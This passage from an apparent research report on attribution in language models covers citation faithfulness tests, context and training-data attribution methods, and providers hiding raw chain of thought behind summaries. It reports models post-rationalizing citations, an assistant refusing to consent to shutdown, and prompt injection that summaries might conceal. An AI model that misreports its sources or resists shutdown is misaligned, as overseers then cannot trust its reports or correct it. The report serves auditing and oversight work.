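Removing the planted words from an originally uncited passage restores the original context exactly. Because the model always picked the most probable next token, it then gave its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and the whole rate is due to the planted words.

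Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the original answer had cited, so every control answer cited them too. Planting the words lowered the citation rate from 100% to between 79% and 90%, so these high rates are not strong evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers instead counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the words, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

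Khan and Bhuyan found the four words in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, which shows why the test by Wallat and colleagues needed a control. It also casts doubt on discarding answers in which the words did not recur. It does not refute the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for documents cited elsewhere, because they too checked whether the model cited the document for the planted statement.

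The two papers' rates differ partly because the tests required different things of the model. Command R+ could add the altered document to its existing citations, as it did for Carl Weathers. Khan and Bhuyan's model could give only one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. The models, retrieval methods and choice of planted words also differed, so the gap between 57% and 14% does not show that either model cites more faithfully.

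### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning, with software rewarding the model when its final answer matched a reference answer. If learning to find correct answers also taught models to cite what they used, the agents should have followed the planted words less often than the base model.

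The agents showed no clear overall improvement over the base model. On the NQ questions, for instance, their attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3 percentage points higher than the base model's. The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so a small improvement remains possible. The researchers had also turned off the agents' ability to search, so the agents were working in an unfamiliar way. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

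This probably happened because the reward ignored citations, so an agent that gave the right answer with the wrong citation lost no reward. Training that also targets citations can at least make them more correct. In *MedAgent-R1*, physicians found that 29.9% of the sampled cited claims lacked support after training that rewarded only the outcome, compared with 5.2% after training that also targeted citations. The sample deliberately included many suspect claims, so these are not overall error rates. The physicians also judged only whether the source supported the claim, and a model could improve on that measure by getting better at finding support after it had already chosen its answer.

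### What a moved citation proves

A citation that moves to the planted words depends at least partly on surface wording. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that a citation in their setting marks where an answer's words can be found rather than where the answer came from. The evidence supports this for the citations that moved. It is less clear that the model answered from memory, which post-rationalization implies in Wallat and colleagues' account.

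In the Joker example, the article about Ledger was in the context in both runs. The model may have read the answer there each time and then, in the second run, cited the passage whose words best matched its sentence. In that case, only the citation would be wrong. Or the model may have known the answer from training and ignored the article. The planting test gives the same result in both cases.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation, that citing the altered passage was a clumsy way of following the prompt. The prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain words from the answer. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

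The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model might answer from memory, look for the passage whose meaning best fits, and cite the article about Ledger both times. The planting would not change its citation, but the citation would still be post-rationalized. The attributable rate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan claim more than the test shows when they say that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions.

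To test whether an answer came from the model's memory, researchers have to change the evidence itself, as Abbas and colleagues did by putting false facts into retrieved passages.

### Inside the decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to add a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, each with one document. The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In a second run, the model received an irrelevant sentence with a similar structure.

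The researchers stopped the model just after its answer and compared the scores it gave to an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, and to a full stop. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other, to find which values changed the difference between those scores.

The question was the same in both runs, but the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question differed depending on whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. Copying that state from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this state as a marker that the document and the question name the same thing. Many later components also contributed to the decision. Disrupting certain ones removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single component could reliably create a citation. The model's state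 at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the decision to cite depended on where the answer came from.

This could help explain the planting results. The Batman cartoon summary already shared the names "Batman" and "the Joker" with the question, and Command R+ cited altered documents far more often when they were relevant to the question than when they were random. But the evidence comes from one small model and very simple documents. In most test pairs, the document that named the right subject was also the one that answered the question, so a model that checked whether a document answered the question would also need to match names. Documents that mention Uganda without naming its capital would be a better test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they cannot rule out that the same components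 helped produce both the answer and the citation.

### How presentation shifts citations

When several documents support the same fact, their layout can affect which ones receive the citations. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded a GPT-5.4 agent as it searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions. They identified 113 pairs of documents, each pair from the same search and supporting the same fact. For one document in each pair, they prepared two versions with the same facts, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and lists or a table. They kept the rest of the recorded conversation fixed and had the model write the final answer again.

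The structured version received about half a citation more per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The other document in the pair lost almost no citations, and the total number of citations did not increase. It remained uncertain whether the structured version was more likely to be cited at all, with an estimated gain of 4.5 percentage points (interval -1.4 to 10.4). The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout alone may not account for the effect. Rearranging the plain version into a list without changing any words produced inconsistent results.

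The experiment also shows that uncontrolled comparisons can overstate the effect of search rank on citations. In the original searches, the agent cited 85.1% of first-ranked documents and 42.8% of fifth-ranked ones, partly because search engines rank better documents higher. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two matched documents, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and did not raise it in a separate set of pairs.

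In 15% of cases, regenerating an answer from an identical conversation changed whether the model cited a given document. Measuring how an edit affects citations therefore also takes repeated runs, to separate the edit's effect from this variation.

For these results, the researchers measured which sources the model cited, not which documents it relied on. If a bank stores payment records in tables and postcode notes as free text, its assistant may cite the tables more often, regardless of which records determine its recommendations.

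### Calculating sources by removing parts of the context

Context attribution calculates which parts of the context affected the output, without relying on the model's own citations. ContextCite, a widely used method from 2024, repeatedly removes random sets of documents or sentences and calculates how probable the original response would be with the remaining context. The model can compute this probability directly, so ContextCite doesn't have to generate new answers and count them.

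*TracLLM* (2025) describes the next step, which fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is 1 if source i was in the context and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the estimated contribution of source i, and b is the score with no sources. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most contributions to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter.

In *Tokengeist* (2026), the score is the logit of the probability, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the invented lending figures, removing the postcode note lowered the probability of "decline" from 0.90 to 0.35. The logit fell from 2.2 to −0.6, so the note would contribute about 2.8. Removing the missed payments lowered the probability only to 0.88, so they would contribute about 0.2.

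The calculation takes much more computing than generating a citation. In the tests for *Tokengeist*, each ContextCite calculation required running the model 64 times over the whole conversation. The conversations had a median of 77 sentences, so a typical one had more contributions to estimate than runs. The result therefore depended heavily on the assumption that few sentences mattered. Removing each sentence separately from a conversation of median length would take 77 runs, plus one with the full context.

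Later methods try to reduce the computation required. AttriBoT reuses calculations between runs, tests groups of sources before individual ones and uses smaller models as stand-ins. TracLLM searches for influential texts in long contexts, where its developers found that ContextCite performed less well. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how many runs are enough to approximate the effect of removing each source, if the model's behaviour meets a defined stability condition.

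An alternative that needs less computation is to use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes at a given step. Buchmann and Gurevych used them to choose citations on two further datasets, with an average relative improvement of at least 10% over the models' own citations. The method worked less well on questions that required complex reasoning. They measured whether it found the correct supporting documents, so the improvement does not show that attention weights identify which documents changed the answer.

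The context attribution formula adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent two records that matter only in combination, or two that each suffice alone. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that the usual methods also ignore influence that passes through text the model has already generated, such as a chain of thought. Suppose the lending assistant's reasoning ends with "this applicant is high risk" before it writes "decline". If the software removes the postcode note but keeps this sentence, "decline" will remain very probable, even if the note was the reason the assistant wrote the sentence. To detect the note's influence, the bank would have to let the model generate its reasoning again without the note, or trace the influence through each step.

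Knowledge from training can also hide a source's contribution. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared models before and after further training on some of the material that later appeared in the context. If an attribution method's ranking of the passages depended only on their content, the extra training should not have changed it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, four methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, produced rankings before and after the training that had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage as new to the model or already learned, but the adapted methods could not separate the two.

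Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Trinh and colleagues want a high score for any passage that contributes to a correct answer, even if the model already knew its content. A score near zero is right for someone asking whether the passage changed the answer, but an irrelevant passage also scores near zero. Running the model with no passages helps to distinguish a passage whose content the model already knew from an irrelevant one. If the model still gives the answer, the information was already in its weights, and removing parts of the context cannot show which training data it came from.

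## Can an output be traced to the training data behind it?

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to an output. In practice, the term covers three kinds of search, which can give different results. Suppose the lending assistant writes "missed payments are a strong predictor of default". A search for matching text would find web pages that contain those words. A search for supporting text would find studies of default rates, whatever their wording. A search for influential text would look for examples whose removal from training would have made the sentence less probable, which might be thousands of news stories and forum posts that never state the claim. Influence is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

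### Matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a text-matching tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its Olmo models together with their training data. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 sorted every position in this text alphabetically in advance, by the words that follow it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For each response, OLMoTrace does the following:

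1. Starting from each token of the response, it finds the longest stretch that occurs word for word in the training data, and drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response, preferring long stretches with rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches into one highlight and ranks the documents by BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query.

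An OLMoTrace search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the matching documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. The search doesn't use the model, so OLMoTrace would highlight the same words if a person had typed the response. A matching document may have had no effect, because the model could have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of others. A document can also influence a response without sharing any of its wording.

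OLMoTrace's highlights can also mislead because the tool merges overlapping matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged highlight may never occur as a whole in the training data. If one document contains "a rise in missed payments" and another contains "missed payments on car loans", the tool could highlight "a rise in missed payments on car loans". Small edits can also make the true source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), written by the developers of a competing tool, reports that renaming the variables in pieces of code broke the longer pieces into short matches shared by many files, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

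Text matching also reveals almost nothing about the source of a one-word output such as "decline", which limits its use for systems that recommend decisions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by an Olmo model and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. This is partly because decisions are short and the tool favours long stretches of text.

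### The influence function

Measuring influence directly would mean removing an example, training the model again and comparing the outputs. Since nobody can do this for every example in a large corpus, researchers estimate the result with an influence function, a tool from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the derivation, which comes down to four steps:

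1. Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over N examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z. At the lowest point, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero.
2. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. This adds ε∇L(z, θ) to the gradient, where ∇ means "gradient of", so the old weights are no longer at the lowest point.
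3. The weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. The curvature H, also called the Hessian, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Moving by Δθ changes the gradient by about HΔθ, so the required move is Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
4. An output f, such as the log-probability of "decline", changes by its own gradient times this move:

Δf ≈ −ε ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula multiplies the gradient of the output, the inverse of the curvature and the gradient of the example's loss. The ᵀ means the products for each model weight are added up. Each of the N examples starts with a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N.

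The smallest useful case is a "model" with a single weight that fits the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss is ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 3. To estimate the effect of removing the 6 on the fitted mean:

- the output is θ itself, so its gradient is 1;
- the curvature is 1, and so is its inverse;
- the gradient of the loss on the 6 is θ − z = 3 − 6 = −3;
- ε is −1/3.

The estimated shift is −(−1/3) × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −1. The true shift is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is too small because it keeps the curvature at 1, but removing one of the three examples also removes a third of the curvature. Dividing −1 by the remaining 2/3 gives −1.5. With a million numbers instead of three, the error would be one part in a million.

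The errors are larger for neural networks. Many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, in which case the curvature is zero in some directions and has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a small constant to the curvature, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to Grosse and colleagues, the damped formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example better or worse, with a penalty for changing its weights or its other predictions. This is a more local question than how the model would have turned out if it had never seen the example.

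### Influence functions on large models

Before 2023, the largest model anybody had analysed with influence functions had 300 million parameters (weights). That year, Grosse and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, analysed one with 52 billion. A complete curvature matrix for that many weights would have more than 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones. They also left out the attention layers.

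They then had to calculate a gradient for every training example they considered. Doing this for the whole corpus would have taken as much computation as training the model. They compressed the gradients of many outputs so that they could handle all of them in one pass through the training text. In most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the total.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examines which training texts most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts, including one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a crew says goodbye to a computer called Hal. When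 the researchers translated the refusal into Korean and Turkish, the English texts kept more of their influence in larger models. Text matching would miss connections based on theme and connections across languages.

Influence was also spread across many training sequences. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of a text would raise the probability of the whole response by about 11%. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. A list of the top ten sources would therefore leave out most of the influence on a typical response.

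These results do not fully explain the assistant's refusal. The refusal came from a larger model that had been trained further on human preferences, while the researchers analysed smaller models that had only been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The analysis shows which texts made such a response probable at that stage. The estimates also had an odd limitation, which was that a text had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and response.

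### Newer methods and their scale

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a method that made it possible to search a whole pretraining corpus. TrackStar compresses the gradient of each training passage to about 65,000 numbers, saves the result once and compares it with the compressed gradient of any later output. The researchers used it on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. The saved gradients took up 87 terabytes.

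The method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes many slightly altered copies of the trained model instead of inverting the curvature. It records each copy's loss on the training examples and on the output. An example counts as influential if its loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on the output. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, this approach also gives an estimated shift of −1.

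On a small image classifier, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing the altered copies well. On the largest models they tried, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC when comparing 400 training sequences with 18 outputs. They did not check its accuracy at that size because retraining would have taken too much computation.

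Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the output and work back to the training data. They train one copy of a finished model to make the output more probable and another to make it less probable, with ten small steps each. The training examples whose loss differs most between the two copies count as the most influential. The method relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly symmetrical, so that if training on an example strongly affects the output, training on the output also strongly affects the model's loss on that example.

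The researchers tested the method on two small models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. For each of four generated sentences, they retrained the literature model without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples. The loss on the sentences rose more than when they removed the examples ranked highest by TrackStar, BM25 or an embedding search. This is direct evidence that the examples influenced the output, but it comes from only four sentences and a tiny corpus. The method has to run both copies of the model over all the training data for each new output, which would be impractical for trillions of tokens.

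None of these methods has clearly replaced the older approach. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of handling curvature on small language models and found K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, the most consistent. TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was always the weakest.

### Influential text that does not state the fact

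Chang and colleagues tested whether influential passages are also the ones a person would cite. For each of about 5,400 facts, such as the country in which a college is located, they ranked all 365 million passages by three methods. They measured how near the top a passage stating the fact appeared, averaging scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They also measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the model took one further training step on a top-ranked passage.

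| Method | Rank score for passages that state the fact | Average rise in probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko (embeddings) | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar selected had over twice the effect on the model. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, a training step on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar selected.

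Many of the influential passages seem to have strengthened a good guess by the model. The model correctly answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia. For a question about the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the most influential passage was a recording credit for an orchestra in Amsterdam.

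However, the test of influence favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights according to the passage's gradient and TrackStar ranks passages by comparing gradients. The test also measures what a passage adds to a finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training, the passages that taught it may have little left to add.

Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, and suggested that this trend might continue. Later evidence has not settled whether it will. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that named only one part if that name was rare. They examined 261 facts that only the first model had learned. On average, 66% of the ten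 most influential sentences for each fact named only one part of it, and 19% named both.

The original finding therefore holds for small models, even for facts that depended on the removed text. Some of it may be an artefact, since 22% of the top sentences were verbless fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to how their scores adjust for length. But leaving out the sentences also reduced the share of well-documented facts that the model got right only from 20.5% to 17.3%, which suggests that models can often piece a fact together from other text. For larger models, Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues, who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found a supporting document among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

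If a bank traced its model's refusal of an application to the training data, it might get a list of pages that mention the applicant's neighbourhood or mention debt, but no page that connects the two. The list could be accurate and still look irrelevant to the applicant.

### DataDignity: finding invented sources

With real facts, researchers rarely know where a model learned them. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, solved this by inventing the facts. They had three language models write encyclopedia-style articles about people, places, organisations and other things that do not exist. After removing near-duplicates and any title that seemed to refer to something real, they had 3,537 articles. They then continued the pretraining of nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and several altered versions of each:

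- Paraphrases kept the facts and changed the wording.
- "Retro-generated" documents put the facts into a different surrounding text.
- Decoys, which the paper calls anti-documents, kept the topic, the names and much of the wording, but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions.

Li and colleagues wrote five short questions about each article and kept them out of the training text. Every model answered each question in its plain form and in four altered forms: with many words replaced by unrelated ones, inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and phrased indirectly. An attribution method then ranked the documents using the answer and, in some cases, the question. It succeeded if the original article, a paraphrase or a retro-generated version was among its top ten.

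The researchers compared eleven text searches, based on shared words or on embeddings, with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines an embedding search with a measure of whether reading a document pushes the target model's internal state toward the answer's words. ScoringModel is a small neural network trained to match answers with the right documents and reject decoys. The researchers tested it on articles that were not in its training data. The table shows the average success rate over the nine models. The first column of results uses whichever text search did best for each model and type of question.

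| Type of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type, and SteerFuse in 32. SteerFuse combines an embedding search with a measure taken inside the target model. About 96% of the benefit of combining them came from the embedding search, although the internal measure did help when words had been replaced. Searches that counted shared words almost never found the right article for the two largest models.

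The best method missed the source for almost a quarter of the plain questions and most of the indirect ones, even though the collection held a few thousand articles rather than billions of documents. ScoringModel also had to learn from thousands of answers with known sources, which an auditor would not have for a commercial model unless the developer had planted invented documents in its training data.

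Because the facts are invented, a correct answer must depend on the injected text as a whole, but the test does not show which version mattered. The training text appears to have included the decoys too. A decoy could have made an answer more probable by strengthening the model's memory of a name, yet a method that ranked it first would be marked wrong. *DataDignity* therefore measures how well a method finds supporting documents. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an output.

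### Checking an attribution by retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways researchers evaluate attribution methods. Retrieval tests, like the one in *DataDignity*, check whether known supporting examples rank first. The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts the effect of changing the training data. To calculate it, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data. They predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset, then measure the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

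The numbers 1, 2 and 6 show what this score can miss. There are three ways to leave out one number:

| Numbers kept | Predicted shift in the mean | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 and 6 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 2 and 6 | +0.67 | +1 |

The correlation is perfect, so the method would get the highest possible score even though every prediction is a third too small. A method with a good score orders changes correctly, but its figure for a particular example may still be wrong.

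Even retraining gives only a noisy measure of an example's effect. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models if the data order or random starting weights differ, and the difference between the models can be larger than the effect of one example. Removing one example at a time also hides the effect of duplicated text, as it did for the two records of the same debt. Calculating Shapley values instead would take many more training runs.

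For these reasons, direct checks exist mainly for small models. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the more local adjustment described above, for networks of up to 810 million parameters, but did not retrain any of their large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting examples.

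The choice of method can also decide a dispute. A publisher that wants payment for its articles might prefer a text search that ranks them first, while the developer might prefer an influence method that ranks them low. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, and argues that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view.

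### Why outsiders usually cannot do this

Influence functions require the model's weights and the training text, and retraining also requires the developer's code and computing power. The developers of most commercial models keep their training data private. A published summary of the data would not be enough for either method, and an outsider given the full text would also want proof that the model was trained on it.

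Open models are the exception. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (Ai2, 2026) describes how two researchers used influence functions to find out which kinds of document shaped a model's ability to interpret other people's beliefs and emotions. Ai2 (2026) also describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Ai2's open data and tools to trace unwanted behaviour. A bank whose assistant runs on a closed model cannot repeat either analysis.

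Even with full access, a trace has to cover several stages of training. The data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct includes 4,575 billion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion for a middle stage and 1.6 billion for the final stage. Though much smaller, the final stage may have a large effect on whether a model recommends "approve" or "decline". The basic influence function assumes one round of training on one dataset. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to several stages, but one of its accuracy tests analysed fewer than 2 million model parameters.

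When training data is synthetic, meaning that another model generated it, access to one corpus may not be enough to trace an output to its original sources. In the *DataDignity* experiment, a perfect trace of an answer would end at an article by GPT-4o, one of the three models that wrote the collection. That is enough if the article is about an invented town. If GPT-4o had written about lending in a real town, the original sources would be in OpenAI's training data, and the article would have no record of them.

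## Is the reasoning on the screen the reasoning the model generated?

The lending assistant's side panel shows reasoning about the missed payments but not the postcode. If the bank uses a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the panel can normally show only a summary of the chain of thought. The summary may have left out something the model wrote about the postcode, so a loan officer can't tell from the panel whether the model wrote about it.

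### Four texts that look alike

Products may label any of four texts "reasoning". The examples below are invented, and all four could come from the same refusal.

| Text | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The model generates it before the answer. | "Missed payments are two years old. Income fine. Borderline. Postcode note says high-default area, so decline." |
| Reasoning summary | Software, often a second model, shortens the raw text. | "I weighed the missed payments against the applicant's income and concluded that the risk was too high." |
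| Explanation in the answer | The model generates it as part of its reply. | "Decline. The applicant missed several payments on an earlier loan (record 3)." |
| Later explanation | The model generates it when somebody asks afterwards. | "The main factor was the applicant's repayment history." |

Only the raw text mentions the postcode, or that the case was borderline.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make a similar division. They start with the model's internal computation, followed by the raw text, the provider's processed version and the explanation in the interface. They argue that each step can lose information or add distortions. For instance, a summary may drop doubts and changes of direction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure this, since their experiments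 cover only the internal computation and the raw text.

The model may also no longer have its earlier reasoning when it gives a later explanation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes a conversation in which the questions and answers stay in the context but the software discards the reasoning. If the loan officer then asks why the assistant recommended "decline", the model has to work out a reason from the file and its own answer, much as another reader would. Even if the reasoning is still in the context, the explanation is new text, and nothing forces it to match the earlier reasoning.

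### What the providers return

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current guide for its Claude models, states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model summarizes the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers get the summary only if they ask for it. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning either. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes nearly the same arrangement for Gemini.

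| Model | Can the customer read the raw chain of thought? | Is there a summary? | Is there an encrypted copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No | On request | On request |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | No | On request | Yes |
| Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | The customer can make one | No need for one |

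(OpenAI and Google may treat models newer than those in the table differently.)

The encrypted copy lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning without revealing that reasoning to the customer. The customer's software stores the copy and returns it unchanged with the next message, and the provider's server decrypts it. A bank could therefore have the full reasoning behind a refusal in its own files but be unable to read it.

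Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. An older Anthropic guide, *Building with extended thinking*, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, and customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" could contact the sales team. The current guide says that no display setting returns the raw text.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and read every token it generates. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss writes its chain of thought to a separate "analysis" channel. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the models OpenAI hosts itself "will not offer this feature for the time being". The programmer Armin Ronacher points out in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the reasoning in the analysis channel is ordinary text between special markers, which the software uses to separate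 it from the answer.

Even specialists confuse summaries with raw reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper on diagnosing errors in reasoning, lists Claude Opus 4 as giving developers raw reasoning, and *Beyond Training* (2026) says that Anthropic returns it to callers who ask for it. Both contradict Anthropic's guides. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says that users of its console can see "the full thinking process", but later says that the console shows a summary.

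Sample summaries from Google Cloud and OpenAI both read like somebody thinking aloud, so a loan officer could not tell from the wording that they were rewrites. In Google Cloud's example, Gemini solves a quadratic equation and the summary includes the words "My gut tells me to try factoring". OpenAI's example, for a question about the capital of France, is also in the first person.

The same limit applies to products built on these models. Palantir says its debug view gives visibility into chain-of-thought reasoning. If a customer selects a model whose provider returns only summaries, the view can show at most a summary, unless Palantir has a special arrangement with that provider.

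### The reasons and the complaints

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse. Its reason for leaving out the summary as well is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Ronacher suggests another reason for hiding raw reasoning, which is that it can be long and confusing to read. In a 2026 discussion started by 0o_MrPatrick_o0 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, participants guessed at companies' motives for hiding reasoning. Several assumed that companies want to stop competitors from training models on it, and others suspected that the raw text would be embarrassing.

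One developer in the discussion refused to use models with hidden reasoning. The developer's main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The model might follow those instructions in its reasoning without the summary showing it. Another participant had considered the same attack but had never seen a working example against an American model. The developer also complained that customers pay for the tokens but cannot see when a model is stuck in a loop. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the hidden part.

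Sometimes no summary appears. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported missing summaries from the o3 model. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that this was known and expected, particularly when a request gives the model tools to use. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that left one type of summary empty on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Gemini users have reported a similar problem. An empty panel is therefore ambiguous, because according to Google it can also mean that the request was too simple to need much reasoning or that the developer had turned summaries off.

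Customers cannot always get around this by asking the model to put its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse such requests, and it categorizes these refusals as "reasoning_extraction".

### What an auditor can learn from a summary

Suppose the assistant generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning about the application and the bank received a 200-token summary. The bill lists the 1,000 tokens, so an auditor can tell how much text is missing but not what it contained.

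Anthropic says that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the reasoning, but a summary could do so and still be useless to this auditor. If the model wrote 40 sentences about payments and income and one about the postcode, a good summary might well leave out the postcode, because the summarizing model can't predict which sentence somebody will later need.

When the postcode is missing from a summary, there are three possible explanations:

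- The postcode had no effect on the recommendation.
- It had an effect, but the model never wrote about it.
- The model wrote about it, and the summary left it out.

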